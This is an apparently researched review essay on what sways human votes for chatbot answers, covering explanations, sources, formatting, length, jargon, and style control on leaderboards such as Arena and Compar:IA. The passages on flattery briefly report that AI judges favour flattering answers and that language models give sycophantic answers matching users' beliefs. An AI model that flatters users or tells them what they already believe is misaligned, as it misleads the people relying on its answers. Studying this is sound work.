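A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could. When one right and one wrong answer were drawn at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For readers who saw the models' normal explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers did better when they looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

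Confident wording misleads voters only when it is unrelated to the chance that an answer is right. Developers could make models sound more confident when they are more likely to be right, but they have a reason not to if crowds vote against answers that say "I'm not sure."

### Explanations, sources and follow-up questions

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how much explanation came with each answer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty. Readers were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident in those with a long one.

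The extra text did not help readers judge. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none on the same measure, where 50% is guessing, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference. Long explanations made readers more confident in both right and wrong answers.

Most of these readers had little knowledge of their own to check the explanation against. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to pick an answer, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

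*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. Its 308 American participants each answered eight yes-or-no trivia questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Of the eight answers each participant saw, four were wrong, four included a paragraph of explanation and four included three working links, and these groups overlapped. Participants could write a follow-up question but would get no reply.

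| Shown with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Wrote a follow-up to a right answer | Wrote a follow-up to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the false answer usually sounded more likely. The researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly.

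Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7, which is the study's closest measure to a vote on quality. Right answers averaged 2.58 without an explanation and 5.52 with one, while wrong answers averaged 2.81 and 5.51. Participants therefore rated wrong answers with explanations about as well justified as right answers with explanations.

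An earlier and much smaller experiment by Si and colleagues in 2023 also found that explanations increase people's reliance on AI answers, so this result has been replicated at least once with a newer model.

Some readers noticed when an explanation made no sense. Three of the 12 false explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other false explanations. Readers can check for contradictions using the text alone, but most participants either missed them or didn't mind. The comparison is loose because the contradictions occurred in only three questions and the researchers had not planted them.

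Links were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Links also impressed people who didn't open them, and several participants wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible.

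The explanation removed most of people's desire to ask follow-up questions, and it did so equally for right and wrong answers. This result matters most for comparing observers with users. Even if observers vote badly because they can't ask for clarification, giving them the chance may not help much when an explanation leaves them with little desire to ask.

Kim and colleagues also ran a preliminary study in which 16 people could question ChatGPT freely. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of them the participant ended up agreeing with it. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer, and had participants repeat the tasks. The final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases.

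This is weak evidence against the value of asking, because the sample was tiny and the researchers had supplied the questions. Someone asking their own question might notice sooner that an answer does not fit. In 11 cases across the two rounds, participants reached the right answer after ChatGPT gave them a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources.

### Lists, padding, jargon, vagueness and flattery

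Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features one at a time, with 100 pairs of answers for each. For length, list formatting and jargon, they used real questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. People compared only the two rewrites, a sensible precaution because rewriting may change a text in small ways besides the feature being tested.

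For each feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. Three people judged each pair and gave written reasons, and the majority vote decided the result.

A majority of three exaggerates any preference. If each person independently picks the altered answer with probability p, the majority picks it with probability

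$$M = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Working backwards from M gives a rough estimate of how single votes would have split and of the leaderboard lead that split would produce. The calculation ignores ties and assumes that p is the same for every pair.

| Feature added | Majority chose the altered answer | Estimated share of single votes | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | about 90% | 80% | +240 |
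| Flattery | about 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Extra length | 33.7% | 39% | −80 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 29% | −150 |

The figure for lists is approximate because Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people chose the structured version as often as reward models did, which was 89.5% of the time. Each figure is based on 85 to 95 pairs with a clear majority vote, so it could be off by several percentage points.

Formatting had by far the largest positive effect. It is also the feature that is most plausibly part of an answer's quality. The experiment does not show whether formatting a wrong answer as a list would also win it votes.

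People disliked padding, while the reward models preferred the longer answer 60% of the time. Wu and Aji's crowd strongly preferred long answers, but the two studies lengthened answers in different ways. A 50-word answer to a question about stress may leave out something useful, so a 100-word answer can easily be better. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o had to lengthen an answer while changing "*nothing* else". The results may differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues because their readers saw only one explanation for each question, whereas someone comparing two versions side by side can see that the longer one adds nothing.

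Seeing both versions probably matters even more for jargon. In one of the paper's examples, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes a claim that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". With the plain version next to it, readers can see that the technical terms are unnecessary. People rejected such rewrites by about four to one, much as Oppenheimer's readers marked down needlessly long words.

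In an ordinary vote, people don't compare an answer with a plain version of the same answer. The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, human annotators preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. The jargon may often have come with real expertise, or annotators may have been unable to tell whether it did. Either way, the experiment probably overstates how many votes a system would lose on a public leaderboard by using jargon.

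To test vagueness, the researchers used questions about research on language technology and judged the answers themselves, because crowd workers would have lacked the knowledge. They chose the vague answer much less often than the reward models, which preferred it about 61% of the time. This is weak evidence about ordinary voters, because the judges were specialists who knew what the study was about, and the psychology experiments suggest that vague text should impress people who know little about the subject.

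Flattery had no clear effect on people's choices, whereas AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. But the flattery was aimed at whoever asked the question, and the human raters had not asked it. The researchers had generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, so a rater who saw the question called insightful may have disagreed with it.

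People who asked the question themselves may react differently from observers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed votes from people who had been chatting with Anthropic's models themselves. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was highly predictive of whether it won. Those votes are observational, so other differences between the answers may have contributed. Still, an observer could well be a better judge of flattery than the user, because the observer isn't the one being flattered.

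### Medical advice and source labels

Medical answers are hard for voters to judge because few can check them, and a mistake can do harm. In *People Over Trust AI-Generated Medical Responses and View Them To Be as Valid as Doctors, Despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people without medical expertise answers to health questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and an AI model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy.

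Participants, who had only the text to go on, could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and they rated the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. Many also said they would follow the inaccurate advice. The answers differed in content as well as style, so the study cannot show which differences led to these ratings.

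Telling readers who wrote a text can also change how they rate it. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave identical medical advice to 2,280 people across two studies. They told some readers that it came from a physician, others that it came from an AI, and the rest that it came from a physician working with an AI. Readers who believed an AI was involved found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and they were less willing to follow it.

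The wording was the same in every condition, so the label was clearly a misleading cue, like the colour of the sentence about Chile. Labels matter less in a vote between two unnamed AI systems, where both answers carry the same label, than when one answer comes from a person or voters know which company made each system. Arena doesn't count votes cast after the names appear, which helps prevent bias from company names, at least among voters who don't recognise a system by its style.

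### Did the edits change only the style?

It is hard to change how a text reads without changing what it says. To illustrate length, Bharadwaj and colleagues start with a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds mentions of jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. Readers may prefer it because they want the extra facts or reject it because they doubt them.

The paper's instruction for making an answer vague told GPT-4o to leave out detail, which removes content by design. The appendix also prints the same instruction for removing list formatting as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the answers in the pairs that tested lists also differed in how flattering they were.

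In the experiment on assertiveness, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when they compared error rates, so the remaining cautious answers may have been to easier questions. That would make the cautious texts look more accurate, but it would not explain why the crowd thought them less accurate.

Confidence is partly content. Changing "I am not sure that the answer is A" to "The answer is A" changes the claim as well as the style.

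The raters may also have behaved differently from ordinary voters. Bharadwaj and colleagues required a written reason for every choice, which probably made people read more carefully than voters on a website do. Steyvers and colleagues told participants in the short-answer experiments not to look anything up, and Kim and colleagues let participants use only the links provided. Hosking and colleagues encouraged checking, but their crowd still missed most of the errors.

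The controlled experiments show that some features of style change onlookers' judgements. They cannot show that the people who asked the questions would have been better judges of the same answers, because none of the experiments gave the same altered answers to both groups.

Most of these experiments varied only one or two features, while real systems differ in many at once. Kim and colleagues found that an explanation and a set of links together raised people's confidence by less than the sum of their individual effects. Adding up the separate effects of lists, confident wording and length would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much a system gains from having all three.

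## Which features go with winning votes on public platforms

On public voting sites, almost every voter wrote the prompt and is therefore an interacting voter, whereas most raters in the controlled experiments read answers to questions they had not asked. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) mentions one exception, the video leaderboards, where other members of the site's Discord server could also vote until early 2026. Visitors to Compar:IA, a similar French government site, can pick a suggested prompt, but *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do so for fewer than 6% of queries.

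We can therefore learn little from these sites' records about how onlookers vote. The records do show which features go with winning among people who know what they wanted from the answer, which is a useful baseline. But counting wins doesn't isolate the effect of a feature such as length, because the longer answer may come from the better system. Style control is meant to correct for this.

### How style control works

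Suppose a system writes long answers and wins 60% of its votes. Its answers may be better, or voters may prefer longer answers. Because answer lengths vary, the system's answer is sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If it wins more often when its answer is longer, some of its success is associated with length.

To put a number on this, the analyst starts by measuring a feature in both answers and taking the difference. Arena divides the difference by the total:

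$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Arena measures length in tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives d = 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives d = 0.33, though both gaps are 20 tokens. Dividing by the total also gives odd results for rare features, since one heading against none gives d = 1, the same as twenty against none.

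The analyst then standardises d by subtracting its average over all the votes and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, z, puts length and headings on a common scale, where 1 means one standard deviation above the average difference.

Next, z goes into the Bradley-Terry formula with a coefficient γ:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

If there are several features, each has its own z and coefficient γ. The computer fits the coefficients and the strengths θ at the same time.

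Each extra standard deviation of a feature multiplies the win odds by e^γ, where γ is the feature's coefficient, so a γ of zero means the feature does not affect the prediction. The strengths θ, converted to points, give the style-controlled ranking. They estimate how the systems would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, assuming nothing else about the answers changed.

### Arena's analysis and its leaderboard today

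Arena introduced style control in August 2024, when it was still part of the research group LMSYS. In the announcement, *Does style matter?*, LMSYS noted that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS added four features to the ranking model: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

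Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28 and turns an even match into a 56–44 split. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold type (0.019) each shifted the vote by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out, those three rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056. Heavily formatted answers tend to be long, so without length in the model, the formatting coefficients included part of its effect.

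| System | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

(Systems whose scores are too close to separate share a rank.)

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length alone, even though length had the larger coefficient overall. How far a system moves depends on how much its responses differ from its rivals' in length or formatting, as well as on the coefficient. Opus presumably used much less formatting than its rivals.

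LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and also more likely to be right, and style control cannot separate the effects of length and correctness on votes. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. In August 2025, however, Arena switched its leaderboard for systems that search the web back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style seemed to have different effects there. In April 2025, it also published a ranking that adjusts for emotional tone, after noticing that newer systems sounded more expressive than older ones. The site's public ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, treats style features as an optional extension, so anyone with the votes can calculate the ranking with or without them.

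The coefficients can change a good deal from one set of votes to the next. Huang and colleagues applied Arena's method to two batches of votes collected on their own site within weeks of each other. In the first batch, lists (0.29) and bold type (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17). In the second, length had the largest coefficient (0.39) and the one for bold type was near zero (−0.01). Each batch had only about a thousand votes, and the assistants had been retrained in between, so some of the change is noise and some may reflect different answers. It would be risky to treat a style coefficient as a fixed fact about human taste, because it describes how certain voters chose among certain systems.

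### The French voting records

The most detailed study of such votes so far is *What Wins a Vote?* by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026). It uses records from Compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened the site in October 2024, and schools and universities use it heavily. Voting works much as it does on Arena, and visitors are unpaid.

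The researchers began with 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. For the main analysis of formatting, they left out three systems with fewer than 100 votes each, which left 137,113 votes on 116 systems. Visitors kept chatting after voting in 11.2% of conversations, so they measured only the text on the screen at the time of the vote.

The ranking model was fitted several times, with more features each time. The table shows the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

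| Feature | On its own | With all five formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (may be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (may be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column comes from the joint model, which covers the 127,092 votes that have every measurement. These figures are on a different scale from Arena's coefficients because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between two answers, whereas Arena divides that difference by the total.

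If two systems are equally strong and one answer has one standard deviation more bold type, that answer's odds of winning are 1.19 to 1 in the formatting model. It should therefore get 1.19 / 2.19, or 54%, of the votes, which is equivalent to about 30 leaderboard points. In the joint model the odds are 1.11 to 1, which gives 53% and about 18 points. An increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety also gives 54%, and the same increase in length gives 52%.

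The figure for bold type falls from 27% when tested on its own to 11% in the joint model because answers with many bold phrases are usually long and usually have headings and lists too. When bold type is tested on its own, its figure also reflects the association between those other features and winning votes. The joint model divides the association among the features, but the division depends on which features are included, and most of the association for lists disappears. None of the figures estimates what would happen if someone added bold type to a finished answer. The researchers also checked whether the features work in combination, for example whether bold type matters more under headings, and found no clear sign that they do.

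Differences between systems account for much of the apparent advantage of bold type and longer sentences. When the analysis ignored which system wrote each answer, bold type was associated with 29% higher odds of winning and longer sentences with 24% higher odds. Accounting for the system reduced these figures to 11% and 2%. Longer sentences apparently looked like an advantage mainly because popular systems write them.

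The main results held when the researchers used only votes on randomly chosen pairs of systems, which made up 72% of the total, and also when they allowed for changes from week to week. But the released data has no user identifiers, so the analysis would count hundreds of votes from one class of students as independent judgements. The published ranges therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

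### Length and vocabulary

The 8% figure for length averages two very different groups of answers. Among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, an extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, enough to win 59% of votes in an otherwise even match. Among longer answers, the increase was only 6.3%, enough for a little over 51%.

Extra length plausibly helps short answers more than long ones because a very short answer is more likely to leave out something the user needed. The method may also widen the gap, since this study counts an extra 200 tokens the same for every answer, even though they double a 200-token answer and add only a fifth to a 1,000-token one. Estimates of how much voters like length differ across other datasets, possibly in part because their answers start from different lengths.

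Vocabulary variety is harder to interpret. The simplest measure divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, but it falls as a text gets longer because words such as "the" repeat. Zilinskas and colleagues instead calculated it within a moving window of 50 words and averaged the results, so a window with 40 different words scores 0.80. This measure had almost no correlation with length (0.05) and gave one of the most consistent results in the study. Its link to winning votes was stronger among long answers (+16.5%) than short ones (+4.5%).

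The association fell to 11.7% when the researchers removed common grammatical words and to 13.3% when they removed capitalised words, which are often names. It was 12.7% with another measure of variety. So names and the choice of formula don't fully explain the association. Voters could still be responding to content, since an answer with specific facts needs more specific words than one that restates the question. This result doesn't conflict with Oppenheimer's finding that readers disliked needlessly long words, because a varied vocabulary can be made up of short words.

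Readability added little, and the researchers were unwilling to interpret the results from any of the three readability formulas. This seems to count against the idea that easy reading wins votes, but it doesn't refute it.

The formulas rely mainly on word and sentence length, and two of the three were designed for English. Chatbots also write fluently almost all the time, so fluency may vary too little for voters to react to it.

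### Subjects and tasks

Bold type was associated with winning votes in all 14 subjects tested, from education (+15.0%) to politics and government (+63.7%). Some subjects had few votes, so the ranking of subjects is unreliable.

The kind of task made more difference. The researchers sorted opening prompts with French keyword rules, a rough method that left about a third unclassified. Bold type went with 38.9% higher win odds in requests for advice and 28.1% higher odds in coding tasks. In translations it went with 11.8% lower odds, but that could be chance. Code blocks, which set text apart in a box, went with 13.1% higher win odds in coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks. The average for code blocks over all votes was close to zero, which hid both results.

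These exploratory figures are some evidence against the idea that voters simply like decorated text. Someone who voted on looks alone would have little reason to like code blocks around code but dislike them around a letter.

### Position on the screen

The order of the answers made no detectable difference on Compar:IA. The system labelled A won 49.94% of the votes overall, and between 49.6% and 50.7% in each of the site's modes. However, the researchers describe the released data as having a "balanced construction", which weakens this evidence because it may mean that someone shuffled the labels after the votes. If so, A would win about half the time however strongly voters favoured one side.

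Arena did find a position effect in one unusual group of votes. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two systems. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did systems from the company whose system had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both effects by adding a term for each to the Bradley-Terry model, much as it does for length.

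The people in these chats had not come to compare answers, and some may have clicked on the first one to get back to what they were doing. The same company's advantage could come from continuity, if its systems write similarly. Arena does not explain either effect or report its size.

### Votes after one exchange and after several

On Compar:IA, 88.7% of votes followed a single exchange, and the rest followed two or more. The researchers used one statistical model to estimate how formatting was associated with winning votes across both groups.

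| Feature | After one exchange | After several exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headings | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

Between otherwise evenly matched answers, bold type corresponds to 57% of votes after one exchange and 52% after several. These figures don't average out to the earlier 19% because this model limits the influence of extreme cases. With length and language added to the model, the figure for bold type still fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the figure for vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

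Visitors who asked follow-up questions relied less on bold type, but they decided for themselves whether to continue, so they probably differed from the other visitors from the start. The comparison therefore doesn't show that asking follow-up questions reduces reliance on bold type. Such an effect would matter a great deal for observing voters, who can never ask.

Two people might ask about the Excel formula. The first gets two correct answers and immediately votes for the better-looking one, since nothing else separates them. The second pastes in a formula, gets zero, goes back to complain, and votes for whichever system fixes it. Bold type matters less to the second person because the answers differ in whether they solve the problem. That person might also have voted on layout if both formulas had worked.

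The way the study counts bold type could also explain part of the drop. It adds up the bold phrases in every reply so far, so in a longer conversation a difference of ten phrases may be spread over four replies and be less noticeable than it would be in one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the study counts lists and emoji the same way, and the association hardly fell for lists and rose for emoji.

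Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type and headings act as signals that help readers find the important parts of a text. They cite a 2018 review by Schneider and colleagues, which pooled 103 studies with 12,201 participants and found that such signals help people learn from teaching materials. Voters might rely on these signals less once they have seen how each system handles corrections. The review offers only limited support for this idea, because it tested whether signals matter less to learners who already know the subject and did not find that they do.

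### How far the rankings move

Adjusting the rankings for formatting changes which system they predict will win in only 5.3% of votes. Adding length and language to the formatting model raised its accuracy from 63.5% to 64.2%, measured on the same votes used to fit it.

The effect on ranks is much larger, because many systems have nearly the same score. With the full set of controls, 36 of the 116 systems moved by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, whose answers are more concise, rose 43.

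Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it off moved GPT-5.3 from first to 47th place and Mistral Medium 2508 from 28th to second.

Matching expectations is weak evidence that an adjustment works, because those expectations came from other rankings and personal experience. Anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to lead will find the adjusted ranking more believable, just as LMSYS was pleased in 2024 to see Claude rise. Some surprises also remain after the adjustment, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, staying in fourth place, well above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

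### Does style control remove bias or quality?

In May 2025, LMArena said style control shows what people prefer when style and formatting are "filtered", which suggests that style distorts the votes. If voters prefer answers with bold type regardless of what they say, removing its influence should give a better measure of substance.

The opposing view is that clear organisation is part of a good answer, so style control would penalise systems for doing something useful.

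Huang and colleagues ran a short extra round of votes between NVIDIA's own assistant and one that GPT-6 Astra had trained from the same starting model. NVIDIA's assistant won 39 of the 65 votes and lost 18. In the style-controlled ranking, which adjusts for length and formatting, the two were level, at 1,054 and 1,061. That ranking leaves out votes on answers that used web search, including some from this round. The raw votes are the fairer measure if the extra length and formatting of the NVIDIA assistant's answers helped users, but not if they merely impressed them.

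Another of their results suggests that style control can miss part of the effect of length. An assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median answer of 61 tokens and was 207 points behind NVIDIA's after style control. After retraining, its median answer was 508 tokens and the gap was 35 points. The content may also have improved, but the French data suggest that length matters far more among short answers. If so, a single coefficient for all lengths would under-correct for an assistant that writes very little.

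Zilinskas and colleagues found nothing in their own data that could settle the matter. Systems that use more formatting have higher raw scores (a correlation of 0.60), but both views predict that. Bold type was more strongly associated with winning among low-ranked systems (+20.3%) than among top ones (+13.5%). This might mean that formatting makes up for weak content, but the researchers had sorted the systems by the same votes they were trying to explain.

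### Comparison with capability benchmarks

A better test compares the rankings with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks marked automatically or by experts and don't depend on what voters like. If style control removes bias, the adjusted ranking should agree with the benchmarks more closely than the raw one does. The researchers tested this on seven benchmarks, using only systems they could match exactly.

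| Benchmark | Systems matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

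Agreement is measured by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. It was lower on all seven benchmarks after adjusting for formatting, but every 95% interval for the change included zero, so the data don't establish that the adjustment reduced agreement. The seven small drops are weaker evidence than they would be if the benchmarks were independent, because the benchmarks test many of the same systems and overlap in what they measure.

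The result for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is the most informative because it covers the most systems. The change was −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054, so a large improvement looks unlikely, at least for those 38 systems. They did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, whose ranks changed a lot on the public leaderboard.

Agreement with Arena's rankings went slightly the other way. Adjusting for formatting raised it in all four comparisons, though again every interval included zero.

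Even a clear result would not settle the whole dispute, because most of these benchmarks check whether the final answer is right and give no credit for explaining it clearly. A ranking that rewards useful layout could agree less with the benchmarks and still be a better guide to which system people should use. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that voting sites publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems wise while nobody knows which is more accurate.

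### An experiment that could decide it

Voting sites could test whether formatting affects votes by showing a system's answer as written to some visitors, chosen at random, and without bold type and headings to the others. Zilinskas and colleagues propose an experiment like this and predict that, if their idea about signals is right, formatting will matter more after one exchange than after several. With visitors' consent, a site could also record scrolling and reading time to see whether bold type guides attention.

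The onlookers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment favoured lists far more strongly than voters on Compar:IA, where lists went with a 7% increase in win odds. But the onlookers compared two versions of one answer rather than answers from different systems, so the gap is very weak evidence about whether onlookers care more about lists than users do.

To settle whether the preference is a bias, the experiment would need both random formatting and questions with known answers, so that the formatting sometimes appears on the right answer and sometimes on the wrong one. Showing the same pairs to onlookers, who cannot question the system, would then test whether formatting misleads them more often than people who can.

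## When voters prefer the longer answer and when the shorter

In most large collections of human votes and ratings, longer answers do somewhat better than shorter ones or about equally well. Shorter answers won most clearly in an experiment with padded answers and when people heard the answers instead of reading them.

### PRISM

In PRISM, each participant scored several answers to their own prompt. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote each one, its position on the screen and 11 other features of the text. Each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, the largest association of any feature. The figure was 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, the next largest, and 1.93 for lists and headings.

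The effect of length was about 0.23 standard deviations of a participant's scores. Treated as Cohen's d, this converts to roughly 56% of pairwise votes, or a lead of 45 leaderboard points. That is enough to change a close ranking, but the effect is small compared with the typical 52-point gap in score between the best and worst answers in a conversation.

The answers were short by today's standards. They came from late-2023 models with a cap on length, and the median was 57 words. The study measured length on a logarithmic scale, so going from 30 words to 60 counts the same as going from 60 to 120. PRISM therefore provides a lot of evidence about whether people prefer two paragraphs to one, but very little about answers of a page or more.

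The effect of answer length on votes rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. People who write a long question may expect a long reply, and a fair answer on a disputed subject has to cover more than one view.

Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still tended to score higher, but by only 1.84 points. Two answers from one model probably have similar content, so the longer one adds less. Participants may also have cared less about length later in the conversation, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

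After each conversation, participants rated their favourite first answer on several qualities. When that answer was longer than its rivals, they tended to rate it as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, though both links were weak. In lens model terms, participants seem to have used length as a cue to factual quality. Chen and colleagues did not check the facts, so the longer answers may in fact have been more factual.

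### PARIKSHA

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a large study in India, found a similar preference among observing voters. It tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers on the research team and at Karya, a data company that focuses on rural and marginalised communities, wrote questions about health, money and local culture. Karya's workers read pairs of answers on their phones, chose one or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three workers judged each of 21,690 pairs.

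The longer answer won slightly more often, and its advantage grew with the difference in length. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and the crowd workers, who judged the same pairs, chose it slightly more often than GPT-4 did. A 60–40 split corresponds to a difference of about 70 leaderboard points.

The advantage shrank above 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that some very long answers contained gibberish, because many of the models wrote these languages poorly, but they did not test this. Readers may also have grown tired of reading.

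The analysis of length did not adjust for which model wrote each answer, and the models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that were barely competent in the languages. Differences between models may explain part of the advantage of longer answers. When the researchers read some of the answers, they found that people tended to prefer friendly ones with good formatting, everyday language and examples. Examples make an answer longer, and readers may have good reason to want them.

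### Datasets with little or no length effect

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains nearly 170,000 pairs of chatbot replies, with votes from people who had been chatting with the assistant. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen replies were on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones. In most pairs, the two replies were similar in length.

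A small average difference in length doesn't show that voters were nearly indifferent to length, because the average is a poor measure of preference. If the two replies are nearly always about equal in length, the winners cannot be much longer on average, however much voters like length. The dataset also covers both harmlessness and helpfulness, so voters could have favoured long replies to ordinary questions and short refusals of dangerous ones, and the two preferences would partly cancel out.

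Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that preferred and rejected answers had the same average length, 49.5 words. They asked four Mechanical Turk workers to judge each of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. A separate group of workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and those scores did not rise with length either. Answers that scored 7 averaged 48.3 words, and answers that scored 3 averaged 49.7.

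The judgements were noisy, which would hide a small preference. A fourth worker's choice matched the majority of the other three only about 63% of the time. The model could also write at most 128 tokens per answer, so no answer could be very long. Bansal and colleagues warn against concluding that people don't prefer longer answers in general.

People judging news summaries showed little preference for longer or shorter ones too. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), the difference in length between the two best systems' summaries was only weakly correlated with the difference in their votes (0.17 for CNN articles and 0.02 for BBC articles). But annotators often gave shortness as a reason for naming another system's CNN summaries the worst. Readers can mark down a summary for leaving too much out even if they don't care about small differences in length.

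### When shorter text wins

Few experiments vary the length of an AI answer while keeping its content fixed, and their results conflict. In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, third-party raters preferred unpadded answers to padded ones by about two to one. But in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers had more confidence in answers with longer explanations.

Listeners are less patient with long answers than readers are. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had people either read GPT-4's answers to 80 questions or hear them in a synthetic voice. The questions were ones someone might ask a voice assistant, such as how camels survive without water. Three people rated each answer from 0 to 2 on multiple qualities.

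| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
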